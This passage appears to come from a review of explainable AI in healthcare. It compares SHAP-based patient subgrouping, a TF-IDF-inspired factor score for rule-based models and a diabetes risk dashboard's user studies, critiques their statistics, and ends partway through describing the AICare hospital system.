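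If we cluster on all four measurements, Ben and Carla are equally far from the example patient, at a distance of 3.0. But the model ignores height, so if we cluster on attributions instead, Carla's distance is 0 and Ben's is 2.4. Carla would join the example patient's subgroup, and Ben would probably be in another. Attributions also share one unit, as Lundberg and colleagues pointed out when they grouped people in a mortality model in a similar way. Patients with nearly identical attributions must also have nearly identical predicted risks.

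A clinician could then see a patient's attributions beside those of the subgroup's medoid, a real and typical patient. *A Machine Learning Model for Risk Stratification of Postdiagnosis Diabetic Ketoacidosis Hospitalization*, a study of children with type 1 diabetes, uses the same SHAP values for both kinds of comparison. The sum of a child's values shows whether the child's risk is above or below the cohort's baseline, and clustering the values gives the subgroups.

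Excoffier and colleagues demonstrated their method on only 120 patients, some of whom had an inflamed bladder. The subgroups matched the medical descriptions published with the data, but no clinicians tried the method.

Escriva (2024), in *Amélioration des explications attributives locales pour appuyer l'analyse prédictive par apprentissage automatique*, ran a broader technical test on 104 datasets. Clusters of SHAP values separated the true classes better than clusters of raw data. Clusters based on LIME did little better than raw data. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour around one case. However, the test favours attributions because they come from a model trained on those same classes, so they already contain information about the classes that the raw measurements do not.

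Schulte-Althoff, Krappen and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records*, applied the idea to falls in a German university hospital, using records from 932,102 patients. They grouped 3,016 patients who had fallen and whom their model had flagged into nine risk profiles, then assigned 9,139 other high-risk patients to the nearest profile. Two profiles had almost the same fall rate (13.8% and 13.6%), but for different reasons according to the model. Rehabilitation and physical therapy stood out in one, and complex treatment such as chemotherapy in the other. The researchers suggest that staff review mobility in the first case, and problems such as fatigue and nerve damage in the second.

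Across all nine profiles, the share of patients who fell ranged from 12.5% to 45.0%, a spread of 32.5 percentage points. Clustering the raw records gave spreads of only 7 to 11 points. But most of the wider spread comes from two small profiles, with 140 and 113 patients. Among the other seven, the share ranged from 12.5% to 18.8%.

The profiles also overlap, with an average silhouette of 0.155. The researchers describe nine as a clinically useful number of profiles, not the only correct one, and a patient near a border could easily have a different label if there were eight. To avoid forcing a match, the researchers did not assign a profile to the roughly 7% of patients who were too far from all of them. They did not test the profiles with clinicians or test whether using the profiles prevents falls.

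### Factors that recur in a patient's rules

Some models consist of rules, such as "if body mass index is above 30 and more than 15 lymph nodes were removed, predict the side effect". Each rule is easy to read, but one patient may satisfy many. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* (Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues, 2026) condenses the rules a patient satisfies into a score for each risk factor. The paper's model predicts arm lymphoedema, a lasting swelling of the arm, after radiotherapy for breast cancer. It is a set of 30 neural networks fitted to the records of 4,177 women, of whom 259 developed the condition. An algorithm extracted 207 rules from the networks.

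The researchers worked with clinicians to sort the model's 79 attributes into 29 factors. Weight and body mass index, for instance, both belong to the factor "BMI". They then adapted TF-IDF, a scheme that search engines use to judge which words matter in a document. In its usual form, TF-IDF gives a word a high score if it is frequent in one document and rare in the others. Here each rule takes the place of a document and each factor the place of a word. The score of factor i is

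score(i) = max over rules j of [(cⱼ / c_all) × (nᵢⱼ / dⱼ)] × 100 × (sᵢ / s_all)

The maximum runs over the rules that the patient satisfies and that contain factor i. In the first bracket, cⱼ is the coverage of rule j, which is the number of patients in the training data that it fits, and c_all is the total coverage of the patient's rules. In the second, nᵢⱼ is the number of attributes in rule j that belong to factor i, and dⱼ is the number of attributes in the rule. sᵢ is the number of the patient's s_all rules that contain factor i.

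Suppose a patient satisfies three rules:

| Rule | Coverage | Attributes in its conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | Body mass index, nodes removed |
| 2 | 100 | Body mass index, weight, mastectomy |
| 3 | 100 | Body mass index, smoking |

Rule 1 has half of the total coverage, and half of its attributes belong to BMI, so BMI gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 from that rule. It gets less from rules 2 and 3 (0.17 and 0.125), so its maximum is 0.25. BMI appears in all three rules (100%), so its score is 0.25 × 100 = 25. Nodes removed also gets 0.25 from rule 1, but it appears in only one of the three rules, so its score is 0.25 × 33.3 = 8.3. Smoking scores 4.2 and surgery 2.8.

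Ordinary TF-IDF would have given BMI a score of zero, because a word found in every document does not help to tell documents apart. Umbrico and colleagues deliberately reversed this part of TF-IDF, since a factor that recurs across one patient's rules has more support as a reason for that patient's prediction. The score does not count recurrence across different patients' predictions. The cohort affects the score through the rules themselves and their coverage.

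The last step converts each score to a number below 1 with the same logistic formula that turns log-odds into a risk. In the example, this removes most of the information in the scores. The scores for BMI and nodes removed both round to 1.00, although one was three times the other, while smoking becomes 0.98 and surgery 0.94. Less information is lost when a patient satisfies many rules, because each rule has a smaller share of the coverage. But no score is negative, so no factor in the rules can end up below 0.5. Unlike a SHAP value, a positive score also does not show whether the factor raised or lowered the risk.

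Running the same analysis on all 207 rules gives a global explanation in the same terms as the local one. BMI ranks as the most important factor, which agrees with medical evidence, and the number of affected lymph nodes and the radiotherapy technique also have above-average importance.

The researchers compared their scores with SHAP and LIME on 3,670 patients, using the 79 separate attributes. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 with SHAP's and 0.35 with LIME's. Their top five attributes had an average overlap of 0.36 with SHAP's, which is between the values for sharing two attributes (0.25) and three (0.43). LIME put the same four attributes in its top five for over 99% of patients, so its explanations hardly varied between patients, although they are meant to be local.

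Agreement doesn't show which method is right, so they also tested how well each one identified the attributes the model relies on. They replaced up to ten of a patient's top-ranked attributes with another patient's values and measured how far the model's support for its original prediction fell. Support runs from 0 to 1.

| Method used to rank the attributes | Average fall in support |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.378 |
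| Counting how often each attribute appears in the patient's rules | 0.299 |
| TF-IDF-inspired score | 0.259 |
| LIME | 0.225 |
| Random order | 0.039 |

The TF-IDF-inspired score did clearly better than chance but worse than simple counting. SHAP did best, but its results depended on which patients it used as a baseline. With different random samples of 30 patients as the baseline, its top ten attributes overlapped by only 0.43. The TF-IDF-inspired score, by contrast, is always the same for a given patient and set of rules.

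In the user study, 29 people looked at four patient profiles in three formats: the raw rules, a radar chart of the factors and a list of the factors with percentages. The participants included AI experts, health professionals, clinical researchers and caregivers. On a five-point scale, they rated the list 3.85 on average for interpretability, the radar chart 3.45 and the rules 2.06. The average ratings for usefulness were 3.82, 3.33 and 2.46, respectively.

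AI experts' ratings did not differ significantly from those of the other participants. The researchers do not give separate averages for the two groups, and with 29 people in total, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Health professionals were only part of the second group, so the result is weak evidence about them in particular.

People rated short lists of clinical factors higher than raw rules, but this is not evidence for the TF-IDF-inspired weighting. The preferred formats also grouped the attributes and presented them differently, as the researchers acknowledge. A list based on simple counts might have been just as popular, and it would have reflected the model more faithfully. The study also measured opinions rather than understanding, since no one had to answer a question about a patient's risk.

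### What a clinician learns from each comparison

Unlike a subgroup or a list of factors, the baseline directly shows whether a patient's risk is unusual. A predicted risk of 15% is alarming if the baseline is 1% but reassuring if it is 30%. The baseline is also by far the quickest of the three to read.

Subgroups can show what happened to earlier patients whose predicted risk came from similar factors. The two falls profiles have nearly equal risks, so they would look the same when compared with a baseline. Each patient's SHAP chart would show the different reasons, but not that hundreds of other patients shared them. If a patient fits no subgroup, the clinician has a reason to look more closely at the prediction.

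The rule-based method lets a clinician see whether a factor matters in several combinations or in just one, whereas a long SHAP bar for BMI could mean either. The rules also contain the exact thresholds the patient crossed, but the radar chart and the list omit them, so a clinician who wants them has to go back to the format participants liked least.

None of the three shows whether a measurement is itself unusual, so a clinician would still need a distribution chart for that.

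## A diabetes dashboard that shows a patient against the whole population

The diabetes dashboard by Bhattacharya and colleagues gives a patient's predicted risk of type 2 diabetes. Distribution charts are central to it and show where the patient's measurements fall among those of everyone in the records. The researchers designed the dashboard to help nurses and physicians find people with undiagnosed diabetes, monitor them and suggest ways to lower their risk.

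### What the nurses wanted

The researchers began with a one-hour focus group of four healthcare workers from a community health centre in Maribor, Slovenia. Bhattacharya (2024), in *Towards Directive Explanations*, identifies them as registered nurses. The group first saw a dashboard that explained diabetes predictions with SHAP values. The researchers had adapted it from an agricultural tool, described in *AHMoSe* (2021), that helps experts choose between models that predict grape quality. The original tool draws a separate chart for every feature, with one dot per case, and summarises the features in stacked bars whose widths show each feature's importance.

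The nurses found the SHAP charts too complex and detailed. They wanted to see only the factors that raise a patient's risk most. They preferred line charts, bar charts and text, which they could also show to patients. Their reaction is weak evidence against SHAP charts in general, because it comes from four people and a design meant for comparing models. In the Pittsburgh focus groups on intensive care, nurses and physicians understood simpler SHAP bar charts well enough to ask what lay behind a particular bar.

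The nurses also wanted to see a patient's records in one place, because going through several medical reports took too long. They wanted to see how the patient was doing compared with others, get help suggesting actions, and show patients how serious their condition was. The researchers turned these requests into four tasks for the dashboard: monitoring a patient's risk, proposing actions to reduce it, working out why it is high or low, and comparing the patient with others.

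### The data and the model

The data came from medical examinations at five primary care institutions in Slovenia. They include measurements such as blood glucose, waist circumference and body mass index, along with age, sex and answers to the Finnish Diabetes Risk Score, a widely used screening questionnaire. The model is a logistic regression that was 93% accurate on the training data and 91% accurate on the test data.

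The model's 91% accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many patients had diabetes. For the data, Bhattacharya and colleagues cite *Development of a screening tool using electronic health records* (Štiglic, Kocbek and colleagues, 2018), which used the 2,073 complete records out of 11,391 collected. Of those patients, 7% had undiagnosed diabetes and another 21% had impaired fasting glucose, a raised level below the threshold for diabetes. If the dashboard's model predicts diabetes in a similar group, a rule that classed everyone as healthy would be 93% accurate. If the model also counts impaired fasting glucose as positive, the same rule would be 72% accurate, and 91% would be an improvement.

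The choice of outcome also affects what the explanations mean. Štiglic and colleagues defined undiagnosed diabetes as a fasting glucose of at least 7.0 mmol/L at the time of the examination, so their data show who already had diabetes, not who developed it later. They did not use that measurement as an input, but the dashboard's model does use blood glucose. Bhattacharya and colleagues do not say how they defined the outcome. If they used the same definition, the glucose reading would nearly determine the outcome, and an explanation that ranked glucose first would only restate that definition.

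The dashboard sorts predicted risks into three bands: low (below 50%, in green), moderate (50% to 75%, in orange) and high (above 75%, in red). These thresholds are much higher than the one Štiglic and colleagues found best for detecting undiagnosed diabetes, which was 12.6%. Probabilities from different models may not be comparable, but a patient with a predicted risk of 45% would be in the green band despite having more than six times the average risk in the 2018 data.

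The dashboard shows no average risk that would alert a clinician to this. *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (Ngai, Bradbury and Homm, 2026) describes a diabetes interface for the public that does show the population average, in a bar chart beside the user's own risk.

### The five components

| Component | What it shows | Local or global | About the model or the data |
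|---|---|---|---|
| Patient information | The patient's details in text and the predicted risk in a ring chart | Local | The patient's data and the model's output |
| Patient summary | The patient's values on charts of the whole cohort, with recommended ranges | Both | Data |
| Important risk factors | SHAP values as percentages | Local | Model |
| Recommendations | Counterfactual changes that would lower the risk | Local | Model |
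| Risk recovery | The patient's predicted risk over time | Local | The model's output for past and present records |

Bhattacharya and colleagues class the patient information, patient summary and risk recovery components as data-centric, but the ring chart and the risk history show the model's predictions without explaining them. The dashboard's only global explanation is the set of distribution charts in the patient summary, which describes the data rather than the model.

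One patient in the prototype has a blood sugar of 7.5 and a high predicted risk. Suppose she also has a body mass index of 33, is 1.70 metres tall and gets little exercise. A nurse opening her record would see a red ring with the word "High" inside it, and could point at the ring to see the exact percentage. The text next to it lists her details, and coloured markers show whether her blood sugar, body mass index and activity are within the recommended ranges. Her age and sex have no markers.

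In the patient summary, a curve shows the blood sugar of everyone in the records, and the part of the curve where the patient's value of 7.5 falls is red. Physical activity has a bar chart because its values are categories (low, moderate and high). Health experts set the recommended ranges for the measurements. The nurse can change a value to see how the predicted risk changes. Entering 5.8 for her blood sugar lowers the predicted risk to moderate and turns the ring orange.

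The risk factors component lists her SHAP percentages, with red for factors that raise the risk and green for those that lower it. A short text compares each value with its recommended range. In the first version of the dashboard, users could only read this list. After interviews with 11 health professionals, the researchers made its values adjustable too, because participants had found it hard to see how the factors affected the risk. Some participants had also overlooked the interactive charts, so the researchers added icons to mark them.

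The recommendations come from DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals. The researchers restricted it to factors that patients can change and used the data to set limits that rule out absurd suggestions. They also rewrote changes in behaviour as advice, so the dashboard recommends 30 minutes of exercise a day instead of a move from low to moderate activity.

Each recommendation comes with an estimate of how much it would reduce the risk and a label of "easy" or "difficult". The label depends on the size of the change, which can differ greatly from the effort it takes. A change in a measurement counts as easy if it is within 10%, and a change in behaviour if it is a single step, such as from low to moderate activity. Reducing blood sugar from 7.5 to 5.8 is a 23% change, so it would be labelled difficult. Reducing body mass index from 33 to 30 is a 9% change, so it would be labelled easy,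 although this patient would have to lose almost 9 kg.

Finally, the risk recovery chart uses her earlier records to show whether her predicted risk has been rising or falling, which the nurses in Pittsburgh had also wanted to see.

### A patient's position is not the model's reasoning

Like any distribution chart, the patient summary does not show how much weight the model gives a value. The recommended ranges do not show this either. For instance, Štiglic and colleagues dropped body mass index from their final model because waist circumference provided much the same information. A dashboard built on that model could still show a patient's body mass index in red, even though changing it would not affect the predicted risk.

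Bhattacharya and colleagues wanted the data-centric components to explain why a factor raises or lowers the risk "without focusing on what the model considered important". The nurses had asked for simple charts and a comparison with other patients. The researchers also argue that access to the underlying data helps clinicians reason from a patient's measurements to a conclusion.

But clinicians can't tell from the charts why a factor raises the risk unless they already know how it relates to diabetes. It's reasonable to expect them to know this for blood sugar, and their knowledge will often agree with the model. However, a distribution chart would not reveal a fault like the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model.

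The recommended ranges are useful alongside the cohort's distribution because a typical value may still be unhealthy. In the 2018 data, 54% of people had a waist above the questionnaire's highest cut-off, which is 102 cm for men and 88 cm for women. A clinician who saw only the distribution could mistake an average waist for a healthy one.

The recommended ranges can also conflict with the SHAP values. The average waist in the 2018 data was about 96 cm, and each extra centimetre raised the log-odds of diabetes by about 0.03. A woman with a 92 cm waist would therefore get a SHAP value of about −0.13, which the risk factors component would show in green, as lowering her risk. If the recommended limit were 88 cm, the accompanying text would describe her waist as too large. Both would be correct, but the text would not explain the SHAP value, which compares her waist with the cohort's average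 rather than with a medical recommendation.

Changing values on the screen shows the clinician how the model's prediction responds, but only for one patient and usually one factor at a time. The resulting combination of values can also be unrealistic. In the interface that Ngai and colleagues tested, changing a person's weight left cholesterol the same, although the two often change together. The researchers warn that such combinations may be unlike anything in the training data, which makes the predictions less trustworthy. The diabetes dashboard could have the same problem if a nurse lowered a patient's body mass index but not the waist measurement.

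A global explanation of the model would have been easy to add, because a logistic regression has one coefficient per feature. Štiglic and colleagues' diabetes model has five features. A previous finding of high blood glucose multiplies the odds of diabetes by 12.6, physical inactivity by 1.9, and each centimetre of waist and each year of age by 1.03. Being female multiplies the odds by 0.47. Bhattacharya and colleagues chose local methods that work with any kind of model, so that the design would not depend on logistic regression.

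Related systems keep parts of the design and change others. *Show Me How* (2025) describes a heart disease chatbot with similar distribution charts and recommended ranges. *EXMOS* (2024) applies the dashboard's design principles to global explanations, including a SHAP ranking for the whole model. *Visual-Conversational Interface for Evidence-Based Explanation of Diabetes Risk Prediction* (Samimi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) combines charts with a conversational agent and analyses ranges of feature values to help clinicians understand what each feature contributes.

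### Leaving out what a patient cannot change

The risk factors component includes only factors the patient can control, such as body mass index, waist circumference and physical activity. It omits age, sex and geographical region even though they can affect the prediction. As a result, the SHAP values on the screen do not add up to the difference between the baseline and the patient's predicted risk.

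The missing part can be large. For a 75-year-old inactive man with a 100 cm waist and a previous finding of high blood glucose, Štiglic and colleagues' model adds about 0.6 to the log-odds for age compared with the average person in the data, 0.4 for sex and 2.0 for the earlier glucose finding, none of which he can change. His waist adds 0.1 and inactivity adds at most 0.6, so a list of changeable factors would cover no more than about a fifth of the total. The missing part is probably smaller in the dashboard's model, which also uses current blood glucose and treats it as changeable.

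The omission also makes some patients look the same when their risks differ. Suppose two patients differ only in age, one 45 and the other 75. With the 2018 coefficients, if the younger patient's predicted risk were 50%, the older patient's would be about 70%, but their lists of risk factors would be identical. A nurse could find both ages in the patient information, but nothing on the screen would show that age accounts for the difference in risk.

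Bhattacharya and colleagues left these factors out because they wanted *directive* explanations, which guide users towards a desired outcome, and a patient can't change their age. They also expected that letting clinicians change such factors would cause confusion, particularly in counterfactuals, which might include impossible changes such as becoming 30 years younger. Leaving the factors out also met the nurses' request to see fewer of them.

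These are good reasons for excluding age from the recommendations and the adjustable values. Ngai and colleagues let people adjust age, and one participant remarked that they couldn't act on getting younger or older. But the reasons are weaker for excluding age from a list that is also meant to help clinicians understand why a risk is high. A clinician who doesn't know that age accounts for much of a patient's risk may expect too much from exercise or weight loss.

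Designers could keep the focus on action without hiding the factors a patient can't change. *A Mobile Application Front-End for Presenting Explainable AI Results* (2026), which describes a diabetes app for the public, recommends separating controllable factors from uncontrollable ones. Combining all the uncontrollable factors into a single extra bar would take even less space, and the SHAP values would again add up to the full difference from the baseline. If the dashboard instead compared each patient with people of the same age and sex, as Chen, Lundberg and Lee suggest, leaving out age and sex would lose much less information.

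## How nurses, physicians and patients used the diabetes dashboard

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested the dashboard in two studies. They first interviewed 11 health professionals about a click-through prototype, a set of linked screen designs that imitates a working program. They then built a web version and tested it online with 45 health professionals and 51 patients with diabetes. In both studies, participants answered questions about the patients shown on the dashboard and gave their opinions of its components.

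### Interviews about the first prototype

The 11 professionals came from the University of Maribor and had backgrounds in nursing and patient care. Eight were between 21 and 30 years old, and only one had experience specifically in preventive diabetes care. In interviews lasting 45 to 70 minutes, they explored the prototype and then answered six questions.

| Question | Successful answers (of 11) |
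|---|---|
| What is the overall risk? | 11 |
| Is the patient's condition improving? | 8 |
| What actions would reduce the risk? | 10 |
| Why does the system show a high risk? | 11 |
| Can you see what would happen if blood sugar were below 6 instead of 7.5? | 5 |
| How do the patient's values compare with those of other patients? | 6 |

The researchers blame the low score on the blood sugar question on the prototype, because its interactive parts were hard to find. They explain the failures on the comparison question differently: some participants did not understand the distribution charts in the patient summary. One was unsure what the distribution showed and asked, "what does the peak mean?" (It marks the most common value in the cohort.)

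When participants explained why the risk was high, all of them mentioned values above the recommended range and the colour red. Nine of the 11 used the patient summary for this, and four of those nine did not use the SHAP values. Four of the five participants who failed the comparison question had also used the patient summary to explain the high risk. They had apparently learned what they needed from its colours and recommended ranges, without being able to read its population charts.

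The participant who asked about the peak was one of these four, and trusted the predicted risk because it was "evidence-based", meaning that it came from patient data. Knowing that a prediction is based on a cohort of patients can evidently reassure a clinician who cannot interpret a chart of that cohort.

Participants rated the patient information, with its ring chart of the predicted risk, as the most useful and trustworthy component. They found the patient summary and the recommendations the most actionable, but some considered the recommendations too generic, and some wanted information that the model did not use, such as diet and current medication. The risk recovery chart did worst, with almost half finding it hard to interpret and only five thinking it trustworthy.

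Many participants combined dashboard components. Of the ten who suggested suitable actions, six used more than one component and four used only the recommendations. Most also relied on what they already knew about diabetes.

### What the researchers changed

Besides the new icons and the adjustable values in the SHAP panel, the web version had working interactive charts and a mouse cursor that changed over them. Pointing at a component showed a short description of it, and pointing at the risk recovery chart highlighted the patient's risk zones. The researchers also renamed the SHAP panel from "Factors Contributing to Risk" to "Important Risk Factors" and swapped its position with that of the recommendations.

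Most of these changes made the dashboard easier to explore. Five of the 11 participants had failed the question about comparing patients, but the researchers report only two changes that would help someone read the distribution charts, the new icons and the short description. Participants had asked for more text. Ngai and colleagues later used text for this purpose in their own diabetes interface, which describes the user's risk in words alongside a chart of how common each level of risk is in the population.

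### The online study

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a platform for online studies, and paid them $10 an hour. The 45 professionals included nurses, physicians and other medical workers from 15 countries. Twelve had less than a year's experience of patient care, and 13 had more than ten years. They worked with all kinds of patients, not just those with diabetes.

The 51 patients had been diagnosed with diabetes at least six months earlier, and 24 had lived with it for over ten years. Since they already had diabetes, the dashboard could not usefully predict their risk of developing it. The researchers included them for their knowledge of the risk factors and their regular contact with health professionals.

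After a short introduction, participants explored the dashboard by themselves and then completed the four tasks behind its design:

1. **Monitoring:** identify the patients in the most critical condition, their current risk and whether they were improving.
2. **Suggesting actions:** propose ways to reduce one patient's high risk.
3. **Explaining the risk:** say why the system gave one patient a high risk and another a low one.
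4. **Comparing:** compare a patient's values with the recommended ranges and with other patients' values.

Participants also had to justify their answers, and the researchers sorted the answers into four grades. A correct answer had a *sufficient* justification if the participant gave all the right reasons and no unnecessary ones, and an *insufficient* justification if they gave only some of the right reasons or added unnecessary ones. A correct answer counted as a guess if the participant gave no reason or misread a chart. All other answers were incorrect. The scores for correct answers below exclude guesses.

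| Task | Professionals correct (of 45) | With sufficient justification | Patients correct (of 51) | With sufficient justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 41 (91.1%) | 38 | 39 (76.5%) | 32 |
| Suggesting actions | 45 (100%) | 31 | 45 (88.2%) | 23 |
| Explaining the risk | 43 (95.6%) | 41 | 45 (88.2%) | 34 |
| Comparing | 33 (73.3%) | 28 | 33 (64.7%) | 28 |

Both groups had the most trouble with the comparison task, which most directly tests whether people can use the population view. Ten more professionals failed it than failed to explain the risk. The same 45 people did both tasks, and even under the least favourable assumption about who failed which, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

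Every professional suggested a correct action, but 14 of the 45 did not justify it sufficiently. Patients gave the fewest sufficient justifications when suggesting actions: 23, against 28 for the comparison task. Patients also worked differently from professionals when suggesting actions. About two-thirds used the recommendations, and some said they used them for quick suggestions but relied on the patient data to see why the suggestions would help.

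### Why comparing patients was difficult

Bhattacharya and colleagues report that most professionals used the patient summary for the comparison task, but nine used the patient information component and answered incorrectly. These nine filtered for one patient at a time and compared the records by hand, which took many steps and led to mistakes. Three others also failed the task, presumably because they guessed.

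These participants may have overlooked the distribution charts, in which case clearer signs on the screen might solve the problem. But some may have seen the charts, failed to understand them and turned to individual records instead. This is plausible given the interviews, and the researchers' account does not rule it out. Both problems could also have occurred together.

The researchers do not offer a similar account for patients, but they report that half of the patients over 50 failed to justify their comparisons sufficiently and 58% failed to justify their suggested actions. They conclude that this group may need a simpler display.

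The comparison score is also an imperfect measure of how well people understood the population charts, because the task included questions about recommended ranges. A nurse could see that a blood sugar of 7.5 was above the recommended range without knowing whether it was unusual in the cohort. The published score combines both skills, so the share of professionals who could read the distributions may differ from 73.3%.

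### The 80% target

The researchers wanted more than 80% of people to succeed at each task. They tested whether a group with a true success rate of 80% could plausibly have matched each score by chance. By their calculation, professionals beat the target on every task except comparing, while patients beat it only on suggesting actions and explaining the risk.

The patients' two successes depend on the formula. The test divides the difference between the score and the target by a standard error, which measures how much scores vary by chance:

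z = (score − 0.8) / standard error

The published results match a standard error based on the observed score, √(score × (1 − score) / n), where n is the number of people. This formula breaks down when everyone succeeds, because the standard error becomes zero. The researchers accordingly report an infinite z for the professionals' perfect score on suggesting actions. The textbook version in Penn State's *8.1.2*, a statistics lesson on testing proportions, uses the target instead:

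standard error = √(0.8 × 0.2 / n)

For the task in which 45 of 51 patients succeeded, this reduces z from 1.825 to 1.47 and raises the p-value from 0.034 to about 0.07. Neither task's result would then be significant at the researchers' 5% level.

The evidence for the professionals' results is stronger. Penn State recommends an exact calculation for a group this small, because an 80% success rate would mean only nine expected failures and the approximation requires at least ten. The exact p-values are 0.038 for monitoring, 0.003 for explaining the risk and less than 0.001 for suggesting actions, so all three scores still beat the target.

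Although professionals missed the 80% target on the comparison, their true success rate could still be 80% or higher, because 33 successes out of 45 give a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 84%. The interval for patients is about 51% to 76%, so their true rate was probably below the target.

A more serious problem is that nobody did the tasks without the explanations. Many nurses would suggest exercise or a better diet to a patient with high blood sugar whatever the dashboard showed, so a perfect score on suggesting actions is little evidence that the dashboard helped. A professional could also correctly name high blood sugar as a reason for the risk from medical knowledge alone, without knowing how much weight the model gives it. No task required participants to predict the model's output for a new patient, as the experiment on loan decisions did, or to find an incorrect prediction.

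### What the ratings show

Participants rated each component's understandability, usefulness and trustworthiness on four-point scales. The researchers published percentages, but the differences are easier to judge as numbers of people. This table gives the number of professionals, out of 45, who chose the highest rating:

| Component | Very easy to understand | Always useful | Always trust |
|---|---|---|---|
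| Patient information | 25 | 27 | 30 |
| Patient summary | 29 | 35 | 31 |
| SHAP panel | 27 | 30 | 29 |
| Recommendations | 28 | 27 | 26 |
| Risk recovery | 21 | 22 | 23 |

The patient summary leads narrowly in every column, beating the SHAP panel by two people for understandability, five for usefulness and two for trust. Even the five-person lead could be due to chance. If five professionals gave the top rating for usefulness only to the patient summary and nobody gave it only to the SHAP panel, the p-value would still be about 0.06. The same lead with any disagreement in the other direction would be weaker evidence.

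Bhattacharya and colleagues write that professionals found the patient information the most trustworthy, although the patient summary has one more "always trust" rating. The answer depends on how one combines the ratings:

| Component | Always trust | Always or sometimes trust | Total score (4 for "always" to 1 for "never") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient information | 30 | 44 | 164 |
| Patient summary | 31 | 42 | 163 |
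| SHAP panel | 29 | 44 | 163 |

The data do not support ranking the three components by trust, because the order depends on how the ratings are counted. The patient summary ranks first if only the top rating counts, but it falls behind the other two, which tie, if "sometimes" also counts. The patient information has the highest total score, by one point.

Usefulness ratings varied in a similar way. All 45 professionals said the recommendations were always or sometimes useful, while 44 said this of the patient summary and 41 of the SHAP panel.

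Patients also rated the patient summary and the SHAP panel similarly. Of the 51 patients, 40 always trusted the patient summary and 35 always trusted the SHAP panel. Thirty-eight found the patient summary always useful and 36 found the SHAP panel always useful, but the most patients, 40, found the patient information always useful. Thirty-three found the patient summary very easy to understand, and 30 found the SHAP panel very easy to understand. The paper's text names these two as the easiest components for patients, but its table shows the recommendations tied with the patient summary at 33.

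High trust is not necessarily a good result, because the model was wrong about 9% of the time on its test data. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) describes the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation leads people to trust an AI system even when its advice is wrong. The diabetes study cannot show whether this happened, because it measured trust without checking whether people could recognise a mistake.

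### Did people prefer a local explanation with a global overview?

The paper concludes that participants preferred data-centric explanations "that provide local explanations with a global overview" over other methods. It is claiming both that people preferred the patient summary and that they did so because it combined the two views.

There is reasonable evidence for the first claim. Although the ratings were close, clear majorities considered the patient summary the most actionable of the five components (29 of the 45 professionals and 35 of the 51 patients). Professionals also used it more than the other components to explain the risk and to compare patients.

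The study did not test the second claim, that a combined display is better than a local explanation alone, because every participant saw the whole dashboard. Participants who rated the SHAP panel could also see the patient summary, which may have helped them understand the SHAP values. The ratings therefore only compare parts of one combined display.

The patient summary differed from the SHAP panel in format as well as in its view of the population. It showed charts instead of a list of percentages, used colour differently, and displayed the recommended ranges with its charts instead of mentioning them in text. In the first prototype, only the patient summary had adjustable values. The researchers removed that difference before the online study, in which the two components received similar ratings.

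Participants' comments suggest that colours and recommended ranges mattered more than the population view. Most professionals who called the patient summary actionable said its colours and charts helped them find the risk factors that needed attention. When explaining their answers, most participants compared the patient's values with the recommended ones. The researchers report that participants found colour coding more useful than the graphical display. A nurse can see from the red colour that a blood sugar value needs attention, without comparing the patient with anyone else.

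The results also don't show a general preference for data-centric explanations. The risk recovery chart, which Bhattacharya and colleagues also classify as data-centric, had the fewest top ratings from both groups on all three scales. Participants had found the chart confusing from the start, which is a simpler explanation for its low ratings than a preference for the global overview. The ratings are still compatible with that preference, because the chart follows one patient over time and does not show the population.

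To test the global view directly, researchers could give two groups the same patient summary, with the same colours, ranges and adjustable values, but show the population's distribution to only one group. If that group judged patients better, the researchers could credit the global view. They could also include some incorrect predictions to see whether the distribution helped people notice them.

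Participants often used several components together, especially to suggest actions and explain the risk. The researchers infer that one explanation can make up for another's limitations. This is plausible, but people shown five components will probably use several even if two would be enough.

The same group later described the result more narrowly. *EXMOS* cites it as evidence about two kinds of local explanation, data-centric and model-centric, and leaves quantitative evidence on combining global and local explanations to future work. In a 2024 review of his research, Bhattacharya also described the dashboard's methods as local explanations. He called most user ratings of explanations "highly subjective" and argued for more objective measures.

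The researchers acknowledge in the original paper that they tested the components together, so the strengths of some may have hidden the weaknesses of others. They planned to study each component separately. They also note that the professionals came from many specialities, and that people who care for patients with type 2 diabetes would have been more suitable participants. They computed the predictions in advance instead of in real time, and the findings may not apply to other diseases.

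The study also took place outside clinical work, so the 44 professionals who responded positively to using the dashboard in consultations were saying what they would like to do and had not yet tried it with patients. More generally, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 user studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* and concluded that the practical value of explanation methods still hasn't been tested enough in real settings.

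Within these limits, the online study suggests that health professionals can read the dashboard. After exploring it without help, most could identify a patient's risk, explain it in medically sensible terms and suggest what to do. The evidence for the population view is weaker, because participants had difficulty comparing patients both in the interviews and online. A phrase such as "higher than 95% of patients" beside each value would state the comparison directly, so clinicians would not have to work out what the peak of a curve means.

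## A hospital system for kidney failure and preterm birth

The population charts on the diabetes dashboard show where a patient's measurements fall in the cohort, but not how the model uses them. AICare, a system that doctors and nurses in Chinese hospitals use in their daily work, has a population view that shows both. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works and 16 clinicians' experience with it.

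AICare predicts the risk of dying within a year for people with kidney failure on peritoneal dialysis, which cleans the blood through the lining of the abdomen. For women pregnant with twins, it predicts the risk of a spontaneous birth before 37 weeks. In cross-validation, the kidney model had an AUC of 0.898 and the pregnancy model had an AUC of 0.740. The system gives each patient a new predicted risk at every visit because clinicians who advised on the design had rejected a single score that left out how the disease was progressing.

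### Weights that change from visit to visit

AICare explains its predictions with *attention weights*, which the model calculates in the course of making each prediction. SHAP values, by contrast, come from a separate calculation afterwards. Zhu and colleagues adapted the model from *ConCare* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), and it works in roughly four steps:

1. A separate small neural network processes the history of each feature, such as every albumin result so far, and condenses it into a list of numbers.
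2. The model adjusts each list in the light of the others, so that a glucose result can count differently for a patient with diabetes.
3. It compares each list with a summary of the patient's condition and gives the feature a score for how well the two match.
4. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 100%, then computes the predicted risk from the weighted lists.

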